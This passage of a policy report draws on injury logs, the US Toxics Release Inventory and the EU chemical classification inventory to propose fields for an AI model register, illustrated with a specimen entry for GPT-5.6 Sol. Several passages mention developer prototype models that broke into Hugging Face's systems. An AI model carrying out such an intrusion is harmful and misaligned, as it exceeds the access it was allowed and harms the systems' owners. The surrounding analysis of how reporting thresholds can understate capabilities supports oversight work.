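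Employers also miss injuries that nobody could mistake for first aid, so vague wording can't be the whole explanation. Rosenman told Michigan Public (2013) that the official survey had counted 250 work-related amputations in Michigan, while a search that included hospital records found more than 600. The survey covers only 5,000 to 6,000 employers in the state, so its estimate for a rare injury is imprecise, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

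A simpler reporting duty didn't solve the problem either. Since January 2015, employers have had to tell OSHA within 24 hours if a work injury leads to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Michaels (2016), in *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program*, explained that investigators of a death had too often found a history of serious injuries at the same workplace. Employers reported 10,388 severe injuries in the first year, according to OSHA. But the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2018) cites an estimate by OSHA's former head that "perhaps 50 percent or more" went unreported. At 50 percent, the 23,282 reports OSHA had received by April 2017 would imply about 23,000 more that employers never filed.

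The undercount also makes trends harder to interpret. Private employers reported fewer injuries and illnesses for 2025 than in any year since 2003, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Private Employers Report Lowest Injury and Illness Count in Federal Records* (2026). Workplaces have become safer if employers miss the same share of injuries every year. But if employers have grown more reluctant to record injuries, some of the apparent improvement is due to missing records, and we can't determine how much from the survey alone.

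### Why employers leave injuries out

Much of the undercount may come from carelessness. Boden and Ozonoff point out that the log is a minor task for whoever fills it in, and that person may never have learned the rules. Some employers wrongly assume that they only need to record injuries that qualify for compensation. Others forget to update the log when an injury turns out to be worse than it looked.

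But employers also have reasons to record less. They may fear that a high injury rate will bring an inspection, and the Department of Labor (2022) has said it wants detailed records partly to find high-risk workplaces. Suppose two warehouses each have 12 recordable injuries, but one logs all 12 and the other logs five. An agency that inspects workplaces with the highest reported rates will visit the one that logged all 12. Kaplow and Shavell's advice to check people who report no harm applies here, and the agency could also choose some inspections at random.

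Workers have little reason to correct the log, because they usually lose nothing when it omits an injury, whereas they lose money if a compensation claim goes missing. Safety bonuses can give them a reason to keep quiet. If 20 packers will each get $500 for a year without a recordable injury, one who reports a stitched hand costs the team $10,000. Federal rules forbid employers to punish people for reporting injuries or to use procedures that would discourage a reasonable employee from doing so, but the rules can't easily prevent colleagues from being annoyed at someone who reports. Employees of an AI company who own its shares may feel similar pressure when a higher rating would delay a release.

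### What inspections and press releases achieved

The effects of inspections are hard to measure because agencies tend to inspect places that already have problems. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate. The studies of EPA's Audit Policy had a similar difficulty.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided selection bias by comparing 409 workplaces that California had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a congressional committee, with no detectable effect on jobs, wages or sales.

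This is strong evidence that inspections make workplaces safer, at least in California. It is weaker evidence about whether firms record injuries honestly, because a firm can fix a dangerous machine and still keep a poor log. The estimate could be wrong if inspections changed how many injuries people reported. Better reporting would hide part of the improvement, while pressure on workers not to report would exaggerate it.

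Publicity can reach firms that inspectors never visit. In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local media and trade publications about violations that led to fines above a cutoff, which was $40,000 according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, except that OSHA publicises the first. If nearby workplaces in the same industry behave better after the first kind of case than after the second, the publicity is the likely cause.

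Employers complied better after a press release and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The evidence suggests employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect.

OSHA can announce a violation only after an inspector finds it, so the figure of 210 doesn't mean that publicity can replace inspectors. Johnson also didn't study companies' own reports. For AI, the closest comparison is a public finding that a developer got a verdict wrong, not the developer's original entry in a register.

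### Sending the logs to Washington

For decades most injury logs stayed at the workplace, and OSHA never saw them. A later rule (OSHA, 2016) required workplaces with at least 250 employees to submit their logs, individual incident reports and annual summaries electronically. Workplaces with 20 to 249 employees in certain industries had to submit only the summary.

OSHA soon proposed to stop collecting the logs and incident reports. According to Waste Today, OSHA argued that someone might identify injured workers from the details, and that the change would reduce the burden on employers. The change took effect in 2019. Under a new administration, OSHA's *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2022) proposed to collect case details again and publish data about individual workplaces.

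The burden argument is fairly weak, because employers already have to keep these records. Privacy is a more serious concern. Under the restored rule, employers leave out workers' names and addresses and the names of doctors and clinics, but in a small town the date and description of an unusual accident may still identify someone. An employer could also object that publishing raw counts makes careful record-keepers look dangerous, which is a good reason to check the low counts as well as the high ones.

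The 2023 version of the submission rule is still in force. Under eCFR's *Electronic submission of Employer Identification Number (EIN) and injury and illness records*, workplaces with at least 100 employees in certain industries must submit their logs and incident reports, and the earlier size limits still apply to summaries. The rule doesn't require OSHA to publish anything, so public access depends on the agency's policy. In July 2026 OSHA published a list of 30 planned regulatory actions, and the law firm Orr & Reno's summary (2026) includes none that would change the rule. The next submission deadline is 2 March 2027.

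An average of 59% of workplaces failed to submit their required injury reports between 2016 and 2020, according to an audit described in Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026). OSHA couldn't tell whether a particular workplace had to file, so it couldn't send reminders or penalise the right employers. Penalties can also be small. In 2025 a Michigan court upheld a $600 fine against a company that had kept its summary on paper instead of submitting it online, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Court Ruling Shows a Hard Copy Form 300A Doesn't Replace Required Online* (2026).

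An AI regulator without a list of unreleased models would have the same trouble.

### What would a second list look like for AI?

Compensation claims exposed the undercount because workers had their own reason to file them, and names and dates let researchers match the claims to employers' reports. An AI regulator would need evidence about the same models from people who don't rely on the developer's classification.

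Incidents are one source, since Hugging Face had good reason to investigate the break-in whatever OpenAI thought of its models. But they provide evidence only after harm has occurred, and a capability that nobody has used yet has no victim to report it. Unlike a workplace injury, which happens whether or not the employer records it, a dangerous capability may stay hidden until someone tries hard enough to bring it out.

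Outside tests can show earlier what a developer's own tests miss. Suppose an independent laboratory finds 20 dangerous tasks that a model can do, and the developer's tests had found 12 of them. By capture–recapture reasoning, the developer's tests find about 60% of the dangerous tasks the model can do in that area. But if the laboratory borrowed the developer's prompts and software, both would tend to miss the same tasks, and the 60% estimate would be too high. The outside testers therefore need their own methods as well as access to the model.

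There are too few developers, and too few verdicts per model, to calculate an industry-wide undercount as Boden and Ozonoff did for injuries. Comparing results task by task is more realistic. A regulator could also reward outsiders who privately demonstrate a capability that a developer has ruled out. This would give them a reason to look, much as compensation gives workers a reason to file a claim.

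Outside tests can be used to check a developer's own results only if people can match the two. Researchers writing for the CDC checked how well Michigan employers reported hospital stays, and recommended adding the hospital's name to the report so that it would be easier to compare with medical records. The equivalent for an AI model would be the exact version tested and the settings used. Without these details, a developer could dismiss any higher score from outsiders by saying they had tested something else.

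## Do public inventories change behaviour, and can their figures be trusted?

OSHA has gone back and forth on collecting and publishing injury records, but the US Environmental Protection Agency has published companies' own pollution figures since 1989. Firms whose share prices fell most when the first figures came out later reported larger cuts in pollution than their competitors. The actual reduction is less clear, because companies often estimate their releases and can stop reporting a chemical once they use less than a set amount. The EU runs a different kind of inventory, in which companies classify the hazards of their chemicals and readers can see where companies disagree.

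### What factories report

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 2007 it covered about 22,000 facilities and nearly 650 chemicals and chemical categories, according to EPA's *2007 Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Public Data Release Report* (2009).

Under the basic rule, a facility in a covered industry must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year. If it uses the chemical in other ways, such as cleaning machinery, the threshold is 10,000 pounds. It reports how much it released into the air, water and land, and how much it recycled, treated or burned for energy. EPA publishes the figures for each named facility.

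Few factories measure every chemical that escapes. The law lets a company use measurements it already has and make a reasonable estimate where it has none. For example, a paint factory that bought 30,000 pounds of solvent and can account for 27,000 pounds in its paint and waste may report that the other 3,000 evaporated. Another factory may multiply its output by a standard emission rate. Each factory reports a code for the type of method it used, but readers don't see the calculation.

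### Did publication make companies cleaner?

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, looked at how journalists and investors reacted to the first release of data in June 1989. The more pollution a company had reported, the more likely newspapers were to write about it. On the day the figures came out, companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value compared with what the movement of the whole market would have predicted.

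Investors had evidently learned something new, perhaps that some companies would face higher cleanup costs or more lawsuits than expected. But the loss was too small to deter the hypothetical AI developer, which saves $50 million by understating what its model can do.

In *Information As Regulation*, Konar and Cohen (1997) followed the firms whose shares fell most on the day their emissions figures became public. These firms later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries. This is consistent with pressure from publicity, but the firms may also have been under pressure from regulators or local residents.

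EPA credited the programme with a much larger effect, because reported releases fell by about 43% in its first 11 years. That figure is weak evidence by itself. No national record of toxic emissions existed before the inventory, so nobody can tell whether emissions were already falling, and other environmental rules became stricter during those years. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui concluded that petroleum refineries' reductions may have been a by-product of ordinary limits on other pollutants. A refinery that installs equipment to meet a smog rule may also capture some toxic chemicals, with or without an inventory.

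Another way to test the effect of publicity is to compare factories that have many newspapers nearby with those that have few. In *Press and Leaks*, Campa (2012) used data on 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions and reported lower emissions. Places with many newspapers also differ in other ways, and may have wealthier or more demanding residents. But the result fits with Hamilton's, and suggests that a public database has more effect when the press reports on it.

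Researchers disagree about whether ordinary people react directly to the data. Earlier research found that the inventory did not influence household behaviour, but Sanders found that households changed their view of how polluted their area was when EPA added more data.

The drinking-water evidence is stronger in one respect, because it concerns violations of legal standards. Amendments made to the law in 1996 require American water suppliers to give customers an annual report on contaminants and violations. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to every customer, cut their violations by 30 to 44% and the more serious health violations by somewhat more.

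Customers can't easily switch to another water company, so the suppliers probably worried more about complaints and local politics than about lost sales. A later study by Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) looked beyond Massachusetts and found more robust evidence that the basic duty to disclose had an effect than that mailing the report or posting it online added to it. Preparing the report may therefore matter as well as how many people read it, perhaps because a manager who has to list last year's violations tries harder to avoid them this year.

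Konar and Cohen, Campa, and EPA all measured improvement with figures that companies supplied, which weakens most of this evidence. A company embarrassed by its first report has a reason to pollute less, but also a reason to choose a lower estimate.

### Checking the figures against the air

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the emissions companies reported with readings from EPA's air monitors. Companies had reported large drops, but measured concentrations had not always fallen by a similar amount.

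The companies may still have been right, because a monitor picks up a chemical from every source, including cars and workshops too small to report. If reporting factories produce 40% of a chemical in the local air and cut their emissions in half, the concentration should fall by only about 20%. Wind and the monitor's location also affect the reading. The comparison is more useful for choosing which reports to investigate than for proving that a particular factory lied.

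De Marchi and Hamilton's other test used the first digits of the numbers. In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. Benford's law gives the expected share for a first digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d). A quantity growing at a steady percentage rate spends longer on low first digits because it has to double to get from 100 to 200, but grow by only an eighth to get from 800 to 900.

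People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly. De Marchi and Hamilton reasoned that if a chemical's monitor readings followed Benford's law, honest reports of its emissions should too. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not follow it.

Again, there are innocent explanations. Engineers round their estimates, and a company can report a small release as a range, which the database may convert to a midpoint such as 250 or 750 pounds. A later paper, *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahran, Iverson and colleagues, 2014), applied the digit test to lead reports from before and after a regulatory change and found that the later reports were more accurate. Digit tests across the inventory have found no sign of widespread manipulation, but they would easily miss a company that multiplied all its true figures by 0.7, because that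 would barely change the digit pattern.

Digit tests would be of little use to an AI regulator because they need hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a system card may contain only a few dozen. Tests by an outside laboratory, the closest equivalent to an air monitor, are much more promising.

### How a threshold produces a fall on paper

Even if every report is accurate, the total can mislead. For example, two factories might clean their machines with the same solvent, which has a reporting limit of 10,000 pounds a year.

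| | Solvent used by A | Released by A | Released by B | True total | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10,400 lb | 4,000 lb | 12,000 lb | 16,000 lb | 16,000 lb |
| Year 2 | 9,900 lb | 3,800 lb | 12,000 lb | 15,800 lb | 12,000 lb |

Factory A used slightly less solvent in the second year, so it no longer had to report. Reported releases fell by 25%, while true releases fell by little more than 1%, even though nobody reported a false number.

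A company can also do this deliberately. The limit applies to each chemical separately, so a factory that uses 18,000 pounds of one listed solvent could switch to 9,000 pounds each of two listed solvents and report neither. This might harm the neighbours if the second solvent is more toxic.

Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used Massachusetts data to estimate that up to 40% of the apparent decline in toxic releases could be due to facilities dropping below the reporting thresholds. The state makes facilities report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release, so researchers can see how close a facility was to the threshold before it disappeared from the data. The true share may be lower, since some of these facilities may have nearly eliminated the chemical. But a researcher who treats a missing report as zero pollution could still badly overstate the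 programme's success.

Studying only facilities that reported every year doesn't fully solve the problem, because it leaves out those that crossed the reporting threshold. These may include both the facilities that improved most and the companies best at avoiding reporting.

Rule changes can also raise the reported total. In January 2001 EPA lowered the reporting threshold for lead from 25,000 pounds to 100, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre that was critical of the programme's expansion. Many more facilities then had to report, so the total could rise even if every facility's lead releases had fallen.

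A facility above the limit may also be able to avoid giving details by filing a short form, which certifies that its quantities are small enough to excuse it from the long one. In December 2006, EPA let more facilities do this to reduce their paperwork, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. For most chemicals, the new rule raised the waste limit for using the short form from 500 pounds to 5,000, provided that the facility released no more than 2,000 pounds. Congress reversed the change in 2009. A short form resembles an AI company's statement that its model is "below threshold", because both give the reader the conclusion without the number behind it.

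The threshold of 10^26 operations in the American AI laws creates the same problem. A developer that trains its next model with computing power just below the threshold doesn't have to publish a report on it, even if better methods have made it more capable than the last one. Someone who counted reports might conclude that the company had stopped building powerful models. It would help if a developer with a registered model had to record when its successor fell below the threshold, and by how much.

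### Europe's inventory of verdicts

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) runs the Classification and Labelling Inventory, where companies report what they have concluded about a chemical's hazards, such as whether it causes cancer or burns the skin. The EU has classified some substances itself, and everyone must use these "harmonised" classifications. For the rest, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), each company applies the legal criteria to the available data. The Commission calls this "self-classification".

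Classifying a chemical as hazardous can be expensive for a company because it triggers legal duties. Kättström, Beronius and colleagues (2024), in *Fulfilling the criteria for CLP classification*, found 20 EU laws that impose duties on companies based on a chemical's classification. Classifying a substance as causing cancer or genetic mutations, or as harming reproduction, triggers duties under 19 of these laws, and seven of them prohibit some uses of such substances or exposure to them. Only four contain duties that depend on a harmonised (EU-wide) classification, so a company's own classification often matters.

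A company also has a reason not to test its chemicals for hazards. Kättström and colleagues point out that the classification law doesn't require any testing. A company that has never tested whether a solvent causes cancer may have no data to classify it with, and the product then carries no cancer warning.

The law partly deals with this by requiring a company that doesn't classify a substance for a hazard to say whether it lacked data, had inconclusive data, or had conclusive data that did not justify a classification. Similarly, when an AI developer classifies a model as "below the threshold", that might mean that the developer tested the model thoroughly, that the results were unclear, or that it had no good test, as OpenAI admitted about long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

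ECHA opened the inventory to the public in February 2012. In its announcement, ECHA (2012) said that it had not filtered the information or checked its quality, and that some companies had classified the same substance differently.

At first ECHA left out some of the notifications for certain substances, and users complained that this skewed the picture. That September it began showing every notification for any substance that at least one company had classified as hazardous (ECHA, *The C&L Inventory to contain all information on hazardous substances*, 2012). Suppose 100 companies import a solvent, and three of them classify it as a suspected carcinogen while 97 do not. If ECHA published only the three hazardous classifications, the companies would appear to agree. With all 100 published, a reader can see that the three companies either know something the others don't or have made a mistake.

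However, ECHA officer Atlason (2013) explains in the presentation *Classification and Labelling Inventory* that the public version left out substances that no notifier had classified as hazardous, unless they were on an official EU list. About a tenth of the notified substances were missing. If every importer of an unlisted substance overlooked the same hazard, the public would not have found the substance in the inventory.

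### How often do companies disagree?

Atlason reported in March 2013 that ECHA had received 5.8 million notifications for 122,000 substances, and that about 25% of the substances had differing classifications. This probably understates how often companies disagree when more than one of them classifies the same substance, because the total includes substances with only one notifier. If half the substances had a single notifier, for example, the 25% figure would mean that companies disagreed about half of the others.

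Other sources suggest a higher figure. In research from 2017, almost 60% of companies had encountered multiple classifications for a single substance, although this counts companies, not substances. DGUV's *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, a page by Germany's statutory accident insurers, says that most substances now have many different classifications. It gives no count, so Atlason's figure, though old, is still the more useful measurement.

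Two companies can classify the same substance differently and both be right. One company's solvent may contain an impurity that the other's doesn't, or one may sell a metal as a fine powder that catches fire easily while the other sells it in solid blocks. But the Swiss chemicals notification authority's *How to notify* explains that companies also disagree because they have different data or interpret the criteria differently. Atlason found that mistakes, such as incorrect hazard statements, were also common.

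Old entries add to the confusion. *Chemical respiratory sensitization*, a 2024 review of substances that can cause allergic reactions in the lungs, treats the notified entries as out of date because companies had not updated them since the 2010 notification deadline. AI models change much faster than chemicals, so any regulator that registers verdicts on them would need to show when the developer last reviewed each verdict.

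### The duty to agree

Companies that have classified the same substance differently must "make every effort" to agree on an entry, and must tell ECHA when they do. The article sets no deadline. In January 2013 ECHA opened an online discussion room for each substance. Only companies that had notified or registered the substance could enter, and they could use an alias.

The public inventory did not name the notifiers. This may have made it easier to admit a mistake, but it also made the duty hard to carry out, because a company that found a more cautious entry for its own solvent couldn't simply call the notifier and ask what data it had.

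The inventory gives readers some help by showing how many notifiers chose each classification, according to *Notification to the C&L Inventory* by Ireland's safety regulator, the HSA. The National Law Review's *ECHA's Redesigned C&L Inventory Available* describes a redesigned version that contains about seven million classifications for roughly 350,000 substances and helps users find the classification with the highest agreement.

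A large majority for one classification is less informative than it looks. If 90 of 100 entries come from importers who copied one supplier's safety sheet, those 90 contain no more evidence than the supplier's own entry. The other ten may include the only company that ran a test. Encouraging companies to agree could make this worse, because the easiest way to agree is to adopt the majority's classification.

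### Does a company now have to justify a milder verdict?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2865* (2024) concluded that conflicting entries made the inventory less effective and led to incorrect classifications. It now requires a company to give ECHA its reason, where applicable, for departing from the most severe classification in the inventory, but the public may not see that reason. The comparison is separate for each type of hazard, so a strict warning for skin burns doesn't excuse a missing one for cancer.

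In the solvent example, a new importer that doesn't classify the solvent as a suspected carcinogen would have to explain why it disagrees with the three companies that do. A single entry creates this duty, however many companies take the opposite view. This is a sensible way to counter the pressure to follow the majority, but one careless entry could oblige dozens of companies to write explanations, although a good explanation should not take long if the entry is plainly wrong.

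A company that introduces a more severe classification than any in the inventory also has to give a reason. This should discourage careless entries, but it could also discourage a cautious company from being the first to warn. Such a company can presumably cite the evidence that changed its mind.

The law is less clear about whether the reasons must be published. Its introductory text says all the information that companies notify should be public, free of charge. A European Parliament summary of the original proposal likewise describes making the reasons available in the inventory. But the article on what ECHA must publish lists the notifier's name, the classification and the date of the last update, and doesn't mention the reasons. ECHA might publish them anyway, but critics have no clear right to read them. The 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act similarly left companies' exemptions on a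 public register but removed the summary of the grounds for them.

The new rules also let a company ask ECHA to keep its name confidential if publication could harm its commercial interests or someone else's. ECHA has to look for unjustified requests, partly through random checks. If it thinks an entry is incomplete, wrong or obsolete, it must ask the company for a correct one.

These changes have applied since 1 July 2026. The EU postponed some of the same law's labelling rules to 2028, but its *Regulation (EU) 2025/2439* (2025) left the inventory date unchanged. According to Landbell Group's *Classification & Labelling and eChemPortal* (2026), authorities expect naming notifiers to help companies agree, but after five months it is too early to know whether it does. Existing entries may also take years to improve, since the duty to give reasons applies most clearly when a company submits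 a new notification or changes its verdict.

### Amounts or verdicts?

| | Toxics Release Inventory | Classification and Labelling Inventory |
|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Amounts released or handled as waste | Verdicts on hazards |
| Who reports on the same thing | One facility | Every company that makes or imports the substance |
| How a reader can find a problem | Compare years, similar factories or air monitors | Compare rival verdicts |
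| What can mislead the reader | Convenient estimates and reporting thresholds | Copied, outdated or untested verdicts |
| Explanation | A code for the estimation method | Reasons for differing verdicts, sent to ECHA since July 2026 |
| Evidence that publication works | Falls in share prices, followed by larger reported cuts | Little so far; disagreements persisted for years |

Reported amounts are better than classifications for following a company over time. If a factory reports emitting 50,000 pounds of a chemical one year and 30,000 the next, others can test that claim, whereas a chemical classified as a skin irritant in both years gives readers nothing to track. But only the factory reports its own emissions, so a reader who doubts the 30,000 figure has to look outside the American inventory to check it.

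The EU's inventory contains different companies' classifications of the same substance, so readers can find entries that need checking by looking for disagreements, without any laboratory work. A disagreement doesn't show which company is right. Comparing entries also won't reveal a mistake that every company makes, which is most likely when they all have the same incentive to avoid a costly classification.

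An AI register could include both scores, which correspond to amounts, and classifications, which correspond to verdicts. Scores would have the same weakness as pollution estimates. Astra's biology results showed that a score can change a lot just because the developer counts refusals differently. A fall in scores between two models should therefore count for little unless the developer used the same method for both or ran the old method alongside the new one.

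### Can readers compare verdicts on AI models?

A hundred companies can import the same solvent, but only OpenAI develops Astra. If OpenAI classifies Astra as High in biology and Anthropic puts one of its models below its own threshold, the two companies don't necessarily disagree, because the models may differ and the companies use different thresholds. Chemical companies apply legal criteria based on a United Nations system used by 83 countries, while each AI developer writes its own criteria.

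The comparison works best for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Several companies may offer the same model, and each could test and classify it. Their classifications might differ for legitimate reasons, just as classifications of the same solvent can differ because of impurities. One company may have trained the model further on biology papers or connected it to better tools. Each entry would have to describe such changes so that readers could tell whether the companies had classified different versions of the model or disagreed about the same one. At present, a company that only hosts someone else's model has little reason to publish its own classification, especially if it would be worse for business than the original developer's.

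For a closed model, a competing classification has to come from an outside tester with access to the same version. If testers such as SecureBio and Irregular also said whether they thought the model met the developer's threshold, readers could compare the two classifications. It would then be easy to adapt the EU's new rule so that a developer who rated the model less dangerous than the tester did would have to give a reason. In this case, the developer should publish the reason wherever it is safe to do so.

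Readers can also compare a developer's classifications over time. If a developer rates a new model below a threshold that an older and apparently weaker model had crossed, it ought to explain whether the new model lacks the ability, the test has changed, or the developer now interprets the threshold differently.

Comparisons between developers would be rougher, but still useful if the developers ran some of the same tests. Suppose two models both score 58% on a set of virology questions, but one company has set its cutoff at 50% and the other at 65%, so they reach opposite verdicts. A reader could ask why the second company chose a higher cutoff, and a virologist may be able to say which cutoff is more reasonable. The difference wouldn't establish that either model is misclassified, since each company may have other evidence.

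## What must a register entry contain for others to test it, and what may be withheld?

To argue that a company's cutoff is too high, a virologist has to know what the cutoff is, which test it belongs to and what the model scored. Earlier proposals for AI registers were mostly meant to tell governments what models exist, and most of them wouldn't help anyone dispute how a model was classified.

### What earlier proposals would record

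In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models. All three contributed to *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024), which developed the idea in more detail. It proposed that developers register a model before releasing it and review the entry twice a year, or pay a fine set as a percentage of turnover. Businesses would have to check that any model they used was registered, so a developer that skipped registration could lose customers before any official noticed.

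The proposal lists 11 kinds of information. Ten describe the company, the model, its training or its protection, such as the number of parameters and the source of the training data. The other is the developer's test methods and results. An official could learn that a model scored 58% on a virology test without learning whether the developer thought this was dangerous. Much of the register would be confidential. Developers would also register only models they were about to release, so the register would not have included the prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

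*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers disclose something closer to the evidence behind a verdict: their risk assessments, any signs of dangerous capabilities, near misses, and cases where internal procedures failed or were not followed. These reports would go to governments, independent experts and other developers, but not to the public. A developer could check its rivals' evidence only if it contributed its own reports. Only governments would receive details of training runs.

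The best starting point is STREAM, a standard for reporting tests in system cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. It has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives. A report earns partial credit for a minimum answer and full credit for a thorough one. Most of the criteria concern how the developer built, ran and scored a test. The last five concern the conclusion: what the developer decided and on what evidence, what would have changed its mind, how it expects the model's performance to improve, how long staff had to consider the results, and whether they disagreed.

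STREAM so far covers only question-and-answer tests in biology and chemistry, though its designers think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. It also has no criterion for reporting who made the decision or how earlier verdicts have changed.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes that the regulator publish a list of the points where developers must make a judgement that science can't settle. For example, OpenAI disclosed that it counted Astra's refusals as successes, but nothing marked this as a choice about which kind of error to prefer. Under the proposal, developers would have to explain each choice but could still choose as they liked. This would make it harder to pass off a judgement as a technical detail. The list would work best alongside STREAM, since readers also need the scores to see how much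 a choice mattered.

### Eight fields and the challenges they allow

A model's name isn't enough to identify it. In August 2026 OpenAI gave some ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol while other products still ran the July version. The models in the Hugging Face incident differed from both, because OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse cyberattack requests. The first field should therefore give the exact version tested, its refusal settings and the date staff began using it. An outside tester who gets a higher score can then show that it came from the same model. If the entry is due when internal use begins, an official can also ask why a model already in use doesn't have one. When it's unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides. The register should include those decisions too, because a model outside the framework may never go through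 its tests.

The second field is the wording of the threshold, with its date. A link isn't enough, because the company may later replace the page. The company should also explain how it interprets vague words such as "many". A critic can then argue that the verdict doesn't fit the wording or that the interpretation is unreasonable. The company can still change its interpretation before an awkward release, but people will notice the change.

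The entry should next give the verdict, including every negative one. "Below", "meets", "cannot rule out" and "not yet tested" should be separate answers, much as the EU's chemical inventory separates missing data from reassuring data. A critic can then respond to "below" by looking for evidence that the model is more capable, or to "not yet tested" by asking for a test. Some thresholds need more than one answer. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity by either of two routes, so the company has to rule out both before it can put a model below that level.

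The fourth field covers the tests, their scores and cutoffs, and the effort put into eliciting the model's capabilities. STREAM asks for the prompts, tools, number of attempts and limits on computing time, and for any safeguards that were active. McCaslin and colleagues show why these details matter with an invented model that averages 47% under standard conditions. With better software, more computing time and the best of five attempts, it scores 64%. If the cutoff fell between those scores, the two tests would lead to opposite classifications. With these details, another laboratory can repeat the test, or an expert can argue that the company didn't try hard enough to elicit the capability.

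A reader also needs to know how close the result was. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on 108 questions about laboratory protocols, for which the cutoff was 54%. If we treat the questions as a random sample of all the questions OpenAI might have asked, the standard error is:

√(0.435 × 0.565 / 108) ≈ 0.048

The 95% confidence interval is about twice that on either side, or roughly 34% to 53%, and its upper end is only just below the cutoff. The cutoff is also uncertain, because it is the 80th percentile of only 19 scientists and so depends heavily on whoever came about fourth. A critic could reasonably ask for more questions or more scientists before accepting a verdict that depended on this test. The same field should include a forecast of how long the model will stay below the threshold, because someone may find a better way to use it. STREAM asks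 for one covering three to six months, or one to two years if the developer will release the weights.

The sixth field records who decided, when, and whether anyone dissented. If the Safety Advisory Group recommended "cannot rule out" and OpenAI's leadership chose "below", outsiders should know that the two disagreed and what the main technical objection was, though not who raised it. Outsiders could also see how long the group had to study the results. OpenAI already has to document the group's decisions and reasoning internally, so this field would take little extra work.

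The company should also write down what evidence would change the verdict, preferably before it runs the tests. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a developer that tells two government institutes in advance that any three of five listed results would raise the model's rating. The developer can still change its mind, but it has to admit that it did. A critic can compare new evidence with the list instead of arguing about what the company meant.

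The last field is a dated history of the verdict and the threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped using its "low" and "medium" ratings and removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks. It gave reasons for both changes, but someone comparing a model from before that date with one from after it could mistake a missing rating for an improvement. The history would also let a critic see whether a company had loosened a threshold shortly before a model would have crossed it.

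### A specimen entry for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026, 12 days before it announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The table fills in the eight fields for Sol's cybersecurity rating and marks what is missing from the card's cybersecurity assessment.

| Field | What OpenAI published | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three related models | Exact version tested, refusal settings, start of internal use |
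| Threshold | The full definitions of High and Critical, from the framework dated 15 April 2025 | What "all severity levels", "many" and "hardened" mean |
| Verdict | High, below Critical | A separate answer for each route to Critical |
| Tests and elicitation | Sol scored 96.7% on a set of hacking puzzles used for the High level. In VulnLMP, the one test assigned to the Critical level, it worked for days on widely used software but produced no complete working attack | How many programs, attempts and hours VulnLMP involved |
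| Margin and uncertainty | Sol gained partial control of some programs, and OpenAI treats all results as a lower bound | How close Sol came to Critical, and how long it should stay below |
| Decision | "We" | Who decided, when, and whether anyone dissented |
| What would change the verdict | By implication, a complete working attack on well-defended software | An explicit list, written before testing |
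| History | The same rating as GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Room for later evidence, such as the July incident |

Other evidence would go under "tests". Irregular found that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges involving real products, but none of the nine hardest. Britain's AI Security Institute watched it complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts, and warned that real networks are larger and more complicated. In a separate announcement, OpenAI named the browsers Chromium and Firefox as test targets and acknowledged that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people may use a model. The register entry should include this information so that readers don't have to combine two documents to learn it.

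A complete entry would have settled part of the July dispute. Nathan Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed that the prototype was Critical, but the card didn't cover the prototype. If internal models had needed entries, even "not yet tested" would have usefully shown that OpenAI was using a powerful model without having ruled out the highest level.

Peter Wildeford wanted OpenAI to explain how the threshold works, and the card nearly does. OpenAI ruled out Critical because Sol produced no "critical severity" exploits in software with standard settings. This suggests that OpenAI took "all severity levels" to include the most severe, as Tyler Johnston suspected it might. If OpenAI had stated this reading in the entry, critics could have argued about whether it was sensible instead of guessing what it was.

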